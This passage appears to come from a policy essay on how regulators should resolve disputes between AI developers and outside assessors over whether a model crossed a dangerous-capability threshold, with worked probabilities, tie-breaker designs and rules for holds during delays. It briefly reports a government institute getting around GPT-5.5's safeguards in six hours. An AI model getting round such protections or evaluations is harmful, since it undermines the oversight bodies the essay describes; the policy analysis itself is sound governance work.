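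The result could depend on how a regulator combined those estimates. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.5%, 0.8% and 3%, the average is 1.4%, which is above the limit, but the middle estimate is below it. A single assessor can shift the average a long way by giving an extreme estimate, while the middle estimate stays within the range of the other two assessors' estimates. Using the middle estimate is therefore safer against manipulation, but the regulator could also overlook the one assessor who had noticed something the others missed.

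### When a developer says no and an assessor says yes

Currently, the developer's answer usually stands, as Anthropic's August finding did after METR questioned it. Something similar happened with safeguards in April 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's protections in six hours and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, but OpenAI released it anyway.

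A split verdict is still evidence of a crossing. If a crossing had a 20% probability beforehand and two equally accurate, honest bodies disagree, the probability rises to 31%. The positive finding counts for more because each body is less likely to raise a false alarm (10%) than to miss a crossing (20%). If the body that said no is a developer that hides half of its positive findings, the probability is about 56%. Either figure would justify precautions that are easy to reverse, but 31% would be a weak basis for a halt.

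A third body could break the tie. Neither side should choose it for that dispute, and it should gather some evidence of its own. If it is as accurate as the other two, a positive finding would raise the 31% to 78%, and a negative one would lower it to 9%. The final results would be the same as with a majority of three, but the third body would have to examine only the models on which the first two disagree, about one in five, which would save a lot of time for experts, who are scarce.

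But a tie-breaker can't settle every dispute by examining the model. In the autumn, Anthropic and METR produced almost identical estimates of Anthropic's acceleration, 1.88 and 1.9 times. People who disagree about whether such a figure meets a threshold of 2 mainly disagree about the standard of proof. The law should set that standard in advance and require each body to give a probability that the threshold has been crossed, so that the tie-breaker can tell whether the bodies disagree about the facts.

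The developer should also have a chance to correct mistakes before the finding takes effect. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured way to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. A short deadline would stop a developer from using corrections to delay the finding.

Bodkin and colleagues' proposed rules for comprehension audits are a useful model for handling the period while a dispute is open. A team that fails an audit can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the original interview, so the team cannot prepare better answers for a second one. If the audit is late, the work pauses until it takes place.

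OpenAI's plan does the opposite and lets the developer release its model if CAISI doesn't finish its evaluation in time. A developer that was slow to provide records could then benefit from the delay. But automatic holds could also be unfair, because an understaffed auditor could stop a company's work by failing to turn up. A law could make the outcome depend on who caused the delay. The developer would face a hold if it withheld access, but could continue under the milder precautions if the certifier was late.
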